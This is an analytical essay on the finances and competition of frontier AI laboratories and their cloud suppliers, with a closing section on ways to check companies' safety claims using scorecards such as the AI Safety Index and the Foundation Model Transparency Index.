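Google can run a laboratory of similar size without relying on revenue from AI customers, because advertising can cover Alphabet's shared research costs, which were almost $17 billion in 2025. Microsoft earned only about 7% of its revenue in the year to June 2026 from its agreements with OpenAI.

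A company with other profitable businesses can keep an AI laboratory going through several bad years, but combining their revenue makes it hard to tell whether the laboratory is worth the money. Gemini's earnings are spread across Google's cloud business, subscriptions and search engine, so nobody outside the company can calculate Gemini's ratio of revenue to compute. A healthy group profit shows that Google can afford Gemini, but not that Gemini covers its own costs.

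A hyperscaler's spending also takes time to show up fully in its profit, because chips and buildings count as capital expenditure. If a company buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it spends $30 billion in cash in the first year, but its profit falls by only $6 billion. The other $24 billion reduces profits over the following four years, even if demand for the chips disappears. While spending is rising quickly, the cash flow statement gives an earlier warning than the profit figure.

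A laboratory that rents from a cloud company has the opposite pattern. It buys little equipment, so it records most of its compute as an expense at the time of use. Tully calculates that Anthropic had a free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after capital expenditure. Jay Goldberg, a Seaport Research analyst quoted in MarketWatch, expects Anthropic's efficient use of capital to be tested as the company takes more direct control of its computing.

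In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capital expenditure on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' total capital expenditure had been growing by about 70% a year and already took up most of their operating profits. A company can't fund that growth from its own earnings for long. If its capital expenditure equals 60% of its operating profit and grows by 70% a year while profit grows by 20%, capital expenditure will reach 85% of profit the next year and 120% the year after. The company then has to borrow, spend its savings or slow its investment.

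Only part of this spending depends on the laboratories. The five largest AI developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran advertising systems, smaller companies' models and other services. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry, so the hyperscalers' returns increasingly depend on whether those two can pay.

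### When suppliers invest in their customers

Several of the companies that sell compute to laboratories also give them money to buy it. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on that company's cloud. Providing the service costs the company $6 billion.

| Step | Cloud company's cash so far | Laboratory's cash so far | What the cloud company reports |
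|---|---|---|---|
| It buys $10 billion of the laboratory's shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion | An investment |
| The laboratory buys $10 billion of compute | 0 | 0 | $10 billion of revenue |
| The cloud company pays to provide the compute | −$6 billion | 0 | $4 billion of profit |
| Good outcome: the laboratory earns $15 billion from its own customers | −$6 billion | +$15 billion | Shares worth more than it paid |
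| Bad outcome: the laboratory earns $2 billion | −$6 billion | +$2 billion | Shares worth much less |

After the third step, the cloud company has reported $4 billion of profit but has $6 billion less cash than it began with. In effect, it has paid $6 billion for a stake in the laboratory, and whether that was a good purchase depends on the laboratory's customers.

It is not improper in itself for a supplier to invest in a laboratory that buys its compute. The supplier may understand a young customer's business better than a bank does, and it may have spare machines that would otherwise earn nothing. The arrangement is sound if outside customers will eventually pay for what the laboratory makes, if the laboratory pays a normal price for its compute, and if the supplier could find another buyer for the machines. It inflates demand when the laboratory orders compute mainly because the investment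 requires it to, or when the supplier's shareholders and lenders treat those orders as proof that the market is growing. The supplier may then build more data centres in response to orders funded with its own money.

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with its suppliers Google and Amazon. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon up to $25 billion, though $50 billion of that total depends on conditions. These investments could cover at most about 28% of the minimum commitments, so customers or other investors have to provide the rest. In the first half of 2026 customers were doing so, as Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

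OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025, more than the $11.9 billion Microsoft had invested in it by June 2026, so Microsoft wasn't just getting its own money back. But OpenAI's costs were more than two and a half times its revenue, so investors were paying for much of the compute that Microsoft counted as sales. If those investors lost confidence, the sales would shrink, even though Microsoft had not funded them itself.

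An AI firm's revenue can also come from its own investors. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of them, $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft. The amount is small, and both companies may have good uses for what they bought, but it would be sensible to exclude it when estimating independent demand for OpenAI's products.

Suppliers' profits need a similar adjustment. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on private-company shares in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on Anthropic. That gain reflects the price other investors paid for Anthropic's shares, and Amazon received no cash from it. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion in debt financing Anthropic's leased TPUs. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose a customer and have to repay the lenders at the same time.

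### The optimists' case and the sceptics' case

The optimists' best evidence is how quickly serving became profitable. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose by 135% in a year while revenue rose by 1,300%. In the first half of 2025 it spent about 88 cents on serving for every dollar of sales, and a year later it spent about 15 cents. Some of this must come from better software and chips, which lower the cost of each task. OpenAI has reported a similar gain, cutting its serving costs by 20% in one step, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Cheaper tasks also widen the market, because a company that wouldn't pay $10 to have an agent check a contract may pay $1.

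They can also point out that the market is very large. Anthropic's prospectus says knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion in economic value a year. The $200 billion in yearly revenue from the earlier calculation is 0.5% of that. Lorica, who is impressed by the company's figures, warns that the value of the work is not the same as what an AI firm can charge for it. Still, 0.5% is a modest share for a tool that does some of the work itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, and he thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

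Sceptics answer that a falling cost per task helps every laboratory. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all do a job for half of last year's cost, competition may halve the price too, leaving customers with the whole saving. Garfinkle argues that AI could become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. The drop from 88 cents to 15 doesn't refute this, because it came when Anthropic had the best coding models and too few machines to meet demand, and margins earned in a shortage may not last.

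Anthropic's reliance on new models also supports the sceptics. If more than 80% of revenue comes from models released in the past six months, one disappointing release can hurt revenue within a quarter. Mowshowitz himself partly blames the third-quarter slowdown on models that users disliked and on a strong competitor from OpenAI. The compute contracts run for as long as 20 years, so to pay for them Anthropic has to release models that customers prefer to competitors' dozens of times. The company told investors about its revenue: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

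Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI compute, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared infrastructure spending with revenue. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That 11% drop seems small for a company that would have hundreds of billions of dollars in bills and too little revenue to pay them.

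Anthropic's 2027 results should be clearer evidence, because the company expects to replace much of its short-term compute with cheaper leased capacity. If the optimists are right, its ratio should climb back above 2 even as prices fall. If the ratio stays near 1.7 after the expensive rentals end, competition is probably forcing the company to pass most of the savings on to customers.

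## Judging the effect on competition

If competition forces Anthropic to pass its savings on to customers, its investors lose and its users gain. Vertical integration can sharpen that competition by lowering costs. It can also blunt it through foreclosure, in which a firm that controls one layer denies rivals an input or access to customers, or worsens the terms. An economist or regulator who suspects foreclosure asks four questions:

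1. Does the firm control an input, or a route to customers, that rivals need and can't easily replace?
2. Can it withhold that input or route, or supply it late, at a higher price or in a worse form?
3. Would it gain more from weakening its rivals than it would lose by not serving them?
4. Would customers still be worse off after counting the savings that integration brings?

Intervention is justified only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. For example, a cloud company may be able to severely harm a laboratory but still have good reasons to keep it as a customer.

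### A cloud that supplies a competing laboratory

Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, resells Claude and owns shares in Anthropic, while its Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its business from the compute it buys.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, but it usually needs 12 to 18 months to arrange more. Google could therefore seriously harm Anthropic for about a year, and less after that. Refusing outright to supply Anthropic would probably breach a contract that runs to 2033 and release Anthropic from its minimum payments. Google would be more likely to keep its newest TPUs for Gemini or demand a higher price at renewal.

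Whether this would pay depends on what else the cloud company could do with the machines. Suppose it withholds $1 billion of compute, which costs the laboratory $1.7 billion of sales (Anthropic's ratio in the third quarter of 2026). Assume that the cloud company:

- makes a 40% margin on compute
- owns 10% of the laboratory
- resells a fifth of the lost sales for a 20% commission
- would make 50 cents of profit on each dollar that customers spent on its own model instead

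| | The machines stand idle | Others rent them at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit on compute | $400 million | None |
| Lost commission | $68 million | $68 million |
| Lost share of the laboratory's profit | $70 million | $70 million |
| Total cost of withholding | $538 million | $138 million |
| Share of the lost sales its own model must win to break even | 63% | 16% |

A cloud company is much more tempted to turn a laboratory away in a shortage, because it loses almost nothing by doing so. Google might well win 16% of the customers who could not get Claude, although many would go to OpenAI. Amazon, whose own models are less mature, would probably lose money by doing the same.

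So far Google has signed a long contract to supply Anthropic with compute and has invested heavily in the company. Anthropic was short of compute in 2026 because it had ordered too cautiously, and there is no public evidence that Google withheld any.

The evidence about what suppliers learn is better. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. FTC staff obtained internal documents, dated up to September 2024, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study mostly doesn't identify which company wrote what. One cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described partnerships as "a bridge until our own model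 is competitive".

These documents show that suppliers had the information and the motive to imitate their customers. They don't show that any laboratory lost business as a result, and the staff said that judging the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the study but dissented from its chapter on possible harms. He called that chapter speculation based on a quick look at three partnerships, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His objection is a fair criticism of the chapter's predictions, but it doesn't apply to the documents, which he thought valuable.

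Some of the study's concerns have also eased. Its staff worried that exclusive contracts and specialised chips would lock laboratories in. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later. But OpenAI has since gained the right to use other clouds, and Anthropic has bought some TPUs outright instead of renting them all through Google.

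Small laboratories may be more exposed than Anthropic. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs in short bursts and could not commit to long deals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity. A cloud company can shut out start-ups simply by selling to whoever commits the most money, which isn't foreclosure but still leaves fewer competitors.

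The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has taken a gentle approach to cloud providers. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, reports that in March 2026 the CMA chose not to prioritise investigations of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services under its new digital powers. Both companies had taken steps on compatibility and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in October the authority thought they could do more, and that in November it issued a new call for evidence. Lower egress fees would make it cheaper for an AI laboratory to leave a provider, but the laboratory would still need to find several hundred thousand chips elsewhere.

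### An assistant built into office software

Microsoft includes its assistant, Copilot, in software that many offices already use. OpenAI reaches more than a billion people a week through ChatGPT, so Microsoft doesn't control the only route to users. But an assistant that summarises a meeting or edits a shared spreadsheet needs access to the programs where people do that work. The CMA counts more than 15 million commercial users of Microsoft's business software. In May 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility with other companies' products limit those users' choices.

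Bundling can shut out a better product. Suppose Copilot is worth $20 a month per worker to an employer, a rival assistant is worth $25, and each costs $8 to run. If Microsoft sells Copilot separately, even at cost, the rival can charge almost $13 and still offer the better deal. If Microsoft instead includes Copilot in the suite and raises the suite's price, the employer pays for Copilot whether or not anyone uses it. The rival assistant is then worth only $5 more than what the employer already has, which is less than the $8 it costs to run.

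Microsoft has a weaker incentive to bundle Copilot than it had with ordinary software, because every request to Copilot uses compute. Bundling pays if Microsoft can raise the price of the suite, or if it keeps customers from moving to a competitor's. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a separate CMA investigation into whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan when it added Copilot and raised prices. That investigation concerns consumer protection, but it also matters for competition, because if customers can easily choose a plan without Copilot, a rival can compete for the money they save.

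Employers get benefits to weigh against the harm: a single contract, and an assistant that already follows their rules on who may see which files. A regulator can keep most of these benefits by requiring Microsoft to offer the suite without Copilot and to give other assistants similar access.

The CMA may soon be able to impose such rules. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Under the legal test set out in Macfarlanes' *Choice screens and data dreams*, the firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Designation would let the CMA write conduct requirements specifically for Microsoft, but it would not mean that the company had broken the law.

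The CMA has suggested that designation could also let it deal with Microsoft's software licences, which an earlier inquiry found were reducing competition between cloud providers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objects in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that a designation for business software can't cover a problem in the cloud market. Whoever is right about the law, this difficulty will keep arising with integrated firms, because they can have market power in one layer and harm competition in another.

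Search raises the same issue. The CMA provisionally found that Google had held more than 90% of UK search for at least 15 years, and in October 2025 it designated the company as having strategic market status. If Google puts Gemini's answers above its search results, they reach nearly everyone who searches in the UK, even if another assistant would have answered better.

### When integration ties a product to one model

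Integration can also hurt users when it stops a product from using the best model for the job. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this harm outweighs the savings.

An established developer sells access to its AI model to a "deployer", a company such as Cursor that adapts the model and sells an application. In a second period, a new developer offers another model of the same underlying quality at a low fee. The deployer chooses how much effort to put into adaptation, and people use the application more when it is better adapted. The deployer's best level of effort in the first period is

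*Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*) / 2*c*

where *θ* is its revenue per unit of use, *w* is the developer's fee, *c* scales the cost of adaptation, and *η* measures openness, meaning how much the developer publishes that makes adaptation easier.

In one of the paper's examples, *θ* is 5, *c* is 1, maximum openness is 1.5, and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. If the developer charges 2.5 and is fully open, the deployer keeps half of its revenue and chooses an effort of 3.1. If the two merge, the internal fee disappears, the merged firm earns the full 5 on each unit of use, and effort doubles to 6.3. This gain is similar to the gain from removing a double margin, except that users get a better product instead of a lower price.

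In the second period, a separate deployer can stay with its developer or switch to another. If it stays, its experience with the old model makes adaptation cheaper, by an amount that depends on a learning parameter, *k*. If it switches, that experience no longer helps, but the deployer can still use whatever the old developer published. It stays if *k* times its earlier effort is at least as large as the old developer's earlier openness. A merged firm has to stay, even when the new model would be much cheaper to adapt.

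The results below follow from the paper's formulas and these values. When learning is this weak, a separate developer does best by charging the high fee immediately and letting the deployer leave later.

| Case | Effort, first period | Effort, second period | Joint profit of developer and deployer | Benefit to users | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.4 | 103.8 | 154.2 |
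| Merged, *k* = 0.05 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 36.1 | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Merged, *k* = 0.15 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 45.9 | 92.8 | 138.7 |
| Merged, *k* = 0.19 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 49.8 | 113.0 | 162.8 |

(Total welfare for the separate firms includes 7.0 of profit for the new developer.)

With *k* at 0.05, the merger is bad for both the firms and their users, because the merged company gives up a cheaper alternative and has learned little to make up for it. At 0.19, everyone except the new developer gains. The case in between, at 0.15, deserves the most attention from a regulator because the merging firms earn more but their users are worse off, so a merger's profitability doesn't prove that it is efficient. Above about 0.192, a separate developer would set its terms to keep the deployer anyway, so a merger removes the fee without depriving users of a better option.

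Cursor probably has a low *k*, since it built its editor to work with several laboratories' models. Tying it to Grok alone would have wasted that flexibility. In an extension of the paper, the merged firm can use the rival model for some of its work, which raises welfare compared with a complete tie. SpaceX's new deal to keep OpenAI's models in the editor therefore matters to programmers as well as to the two companies.

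The paper leaves out several things that matter in practice. It considers only one deployer, so it can't show what happens when a merged firm refuses to supply other application makers, or when laboratories buy so many deployers that new developers can't find enough customers. It also assumes the two models are equally capable. In the main version the new developer always enters the market, though in an extension it first weighs the cost of entry.

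Xu and colleagues also warn regulators that forcing developers to be more open can leave users worse off overall. A developer may charge a deployer a low fee now because it expects to keep that deployer later. If full openness makes switching too easy, the developer loses that reason and raises the fee.

### The evidence that competition is working

Akimitsu argues that critics are looking at the wrong layers. He measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index is about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud services, equivalent to roughly nine and seven equal firms. Both are below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and no frontier AI firm owns that layer.

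The index depends on how the market is defined. A company that needs the best coding model may have only three realistic choices, and a market of three equal firms would score 3,333. The index also counts Google and Anthropic as independent, although Google supplies Anthropic, resells its models and owns part of it. Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a customer may have many models to choose from that all depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or platform. He cites the European Commission, which in its 2024 analysis of generative AI treated key inputs, partnerships, cloud services and distribution as potential sources of market power.

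However, Anthropic and OpenAI each have several suppliers. A cloud company that treated either badly would risk contracts worth more than $100 billion, and other laboratories would notice.

Models with published weights give application makers another way to avoid depending on a frontier laboratory, as Cursor did when it built Composer on Kimi. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Xu and colleagues. Models with published weights limit what a frontier laboratory can charge for routine work, but they protect customers less if they need the best model available. Developers can also stop publishing weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but did not release those of Muse Spark in 2026.

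In 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, because training costs so much and serving one more customer costs so little. They worried that the winner would extend its power into the applications built on its model. Fixed costs have kept growing since then, but several firms have been able to pay them. Vipra and Korinek also expected strong competition among less capable models, and this has happened.

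OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices too. Costs are also falling, which weakens the cuts as evidence of competition. Anthropic's prices in the first half of 2026 were still far above the cost of answering a request, though the revenue also had to cover research.

For now, there is more reason to worry about foreclosure in office software and search than in cloud services. A laboratory negotiates billion-dollar contracts with several cloud providers and employs people to monitor how each one performs, whereas an office worker mostly uses the assistant already on the screen.

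### Signs of real foreclosure

| What to compare | What would suggest foreclosure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of new chips | The cloud's own laboratory gets them on time while outside laboratories wait | The outside laboratories ordered later |
| The price of model access and the price of the owner's app | An equally efficient app maker would lose money if it matched the owner's price | Discounts that the app maker could also get |
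| Access to new models | The owner's products get them months before API customers do | Safety limits that apply to every outside customer |
| Use of rival assistants | It falls when a bundle arrives, even among people who preferred the rival | People value having everything in one program |
| A supplier's new products | They target a partner's best customers soon after the supplier sees its sales data | Public demand for the same product |
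| Prices after rivals leave | They rise faster than costs | A shortage of chips or power |

The most telling comparison is between how the firm treats customers that compete with it and how it treats similar customers that don't. If Google delivered TPUs late to everyone, that would point to a production problem. If it delivered them on time to a drug company but late to Anthropic, under similar contracts signed at the same time, it would need to explain the difference. Outsiders can rarely see delivery records, but a competition authority can demand them.

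## Methods for checking claims of responsible development

Hardly anyone can demand a frontier AI firm's safety records the way a competition authority can demand its delivery records. Most people have to judge the firm's claims of responsibility from what it publishes and what others find out. Many of the claims are in its safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Others are in blog posts, pledges to governments and system cards, which come with a model and report its tests, limits and safeguards.

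### Checking a single claim

1. **Copy the claim** word for word, with its date, and save the page, because companies edit their websites.
2. **Classify it.** A promise says what the firm will do, a description says what it already does, and an aspiration says what it hopes for. The "responsible development" in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is an aspiration.
3. **Write down what would count as keeping it**, before looking at the evidence. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the standard to suit the firm, or to suit one's opinion of the firm.
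4. **Look for evidence the firm did not write**, such as outside testers' reports, court records, regulators' findings and statements by former staff.
5. **Compare successive versions of the policy**, noting which words changed, when, and whether the firm announced it.
6. **Record the result** as kept, partly kept, broken, withdrawn or untestable.

Suppose that in March 2025 an invented company, Larkfield, promised, "Before we release a flagship model, outside experts will test it for dangerous capabilities, and we will publish their findings." A reasonable standard is that testers whom Larkfield doesn't employ finish their work before the public can use the model, and that their own conclusions are public by release day. Larkfield then releases four models.

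| Model | What the evidence shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The testers' website shows that they finished two weeks early, and their report came out with the model | Kept |
| November 2025 | The testers finished in time, but Larkfield published only a one-paragraph summary | Partly kept |
| February 2026 | The testers say they first got access four days after release | Broken |
| July 2026 | There was no outside testing, but in April Larkfield had changed its policy to "we will work with outside experts where appropriate" | Withdrawn |

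If Larkfield had changed the policy in August, after releasing the fourth model, the last result would be "broken". Withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it, but a promise protects nobody if the firm drops it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The record should therefore include the firm's reason, which may be that it found a better safeguard. The new wording is untestable because Larkfield can always say that testing was not appropriate.

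Choosing the claims needs as much care as checking them. Someone who collects only promises that made the news will find that most were broken. A fairer method is to check every sentence containing "we will" in one document.

Outside evidence also varies in independence. A tester may depend on the firm for money, access to the model or permission to publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, began asking firms about such ties in its summer edition. Its reviewers thought that OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence by paying them.

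### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the commitments. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The researchers did not use news reports, leaks or outside analysis.

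The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other firms | 53% |
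| Red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir full marks in one place and zero in another, which changes the average by six points.

The top score is also less impressive than it looks, because companies that don't make sound or image models got full credit for marking the output of such models. That credit is worth 4 of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

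A zero is harder to interpret, because it means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company. The company may have broken its commitment, or kept it without publishing adequate evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so many zeros on the other seven belong under "untestable" in the procedure above, rather than "broken".

Wang and colleagues reply that the commitments were meant to earn public trust, so it is fair to judge companies on what the public can see. Companies could also have raised their scores by publishing more. Secrecy may be justified for some security measures, but at least one company met each indicator on protecting model weights, so others could probably have disclosed more.

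The study also shows that governments can word commitments badly. The companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that required. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so they gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

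### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. In July 2026 it published the fourth edition of its index, covering nine companies. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A+ counts as 4.3 points, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

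| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
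| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety was the weakest area, or tied for weakest, for all nine firms. It covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three firms had no explicit strategy for this, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

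OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and used more outside testers. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the models assessed. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

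Five of the companies had published safety frameworks. The reviewers complained that few of the frameworks contained measurable thresholds, and that the four leading firms had weakened their promises to pause development. In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblower policies. xAI failed on current harms after reports that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including minors.

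### Two measures of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from training data to the enforcement of rules for users. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46 (43 in another passage of the paper), Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

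Twelve of the companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough information to repeat those tests.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better evidence of a decline in transparency. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

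Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what happens after a model's release. The organisation is a non-profit founded by several large technology companies. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, it reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 companies and divided its four main practices into 19 activities. The report compares the leaders in each practice with the other companies and does not give companies an overall score.

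| Practice | Leaders' progress | Others' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (its two tables differ) |
| Sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and rule violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing users' feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but not how often people misuse their models in most other ways. The public therefore usually can't test a claim that a model rarely causes harm.

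### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

The transparency index measures only disclosure, so a high score isn't evidence of safety. IBM scored 95 on it but 53% on the White House commitments, including zero for red-teaming. The two assessments used different dates and standards, but a company can do well on one and poorly on the other.

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticised the first edition of the transparency index, from 2023, for giving too much weight to things companies can fix on paper without changing much. It also said the index contained factual errors and was biased against open models. The index's researchers have since tightened some indicators. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

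The Future of Life Institute tries harder to measure conduct in its index, but only one of the six domains, current harms, is mainly about results. Meta scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in that domain but ranks fourth overall, ahead of both, largely because it has published a safety framework and more of its risk assessments. Those documents may reflect real work, but they also give the reviewers more to grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

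Defenders of scorecards reply that disclosure is useful in itself, because nobody can check a policy they can't read. Scorecards can also lead companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies gave the transparency researchers new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In the White House study, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate about how they protected model weights, while 8 of 13 in the 2025 transparency index had published adequate information. The two studies assessed different groups of companies by different standards, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

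Vertical integration affects how much a firm can disclose. Partnership on AI notes that companies hosting their own services can study how people use their models without compromising privacy. IBM and Writer, which sell to other businesses, told the transparency researchers that they lacked much of this information. A company still earns the point on the index if it says who holds the missing information, such as a cloud provider that has the energy data.

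Owning computing hardware doesn't seem to make firms more willing to disclose information about it. The established technology companies in the index all said they used their own computing clusters. Not counting that disclosure, they disclosed 19% of the information on compute, while the start-ups disclosed 21%. An integrated firm has less excuse for not reporting this information, so failing to report it should count against the firm more.

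### How far the scorers agree

Two people independently scored every item in the White House study and the transparency index, then discussed their disagreements. They initially agreed on 75.6% of items in the White House study and 89.4% in the transparency index.

Those figures include some agreement by luck. If two people each awarded points 53% of the time at random, they would agree on about half the items. A common correction is:

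(actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between scorers, corrected for chance, was about 0.51 in the White House study and 0.78 in the transparency index, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the White House study, the scorers initially disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators. OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so the study is not good evidence that OpenAI kept its commitments better.

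Agreement between scorers also doesn't show that a score is right, since both may have missed the same document. Wan and colleagues checked for missed information by having an AI agent repeat the search for the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information they had found on an average of eight. The agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies, but people checked everything the agent found.

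Outsiders can't do this calculation for the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Reviewers can also weigh the indicators in a domain as they like, and they don't all grade every domain. Confidentiality may let them be franker about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. That would show whether a C came from reviewers who agreed or from a panel split evenly between As and Fs.

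### Advocacy and surveys

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a subject it also campaigns on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company can disagree with that statement and still have excellent safety practices.

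This indicator is one of ten in its domain, so if reviewers weighed the ten equally, it could directly change a company's overall score by at most 0.07, much less than the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If no company endorsed the statement, the indicator lowered every score without changing the companies' ranking.

The choice of reviewers could matter more. The Future of Life Institute looked for experts without conflicts of interest, and most of the reviewers are academics. But some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded a group that advocates AI regulation, and one indicator concerns companies' positions on such regulation. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. He may well be right, but a panel with other views might have given higher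 grades for the same evidence.

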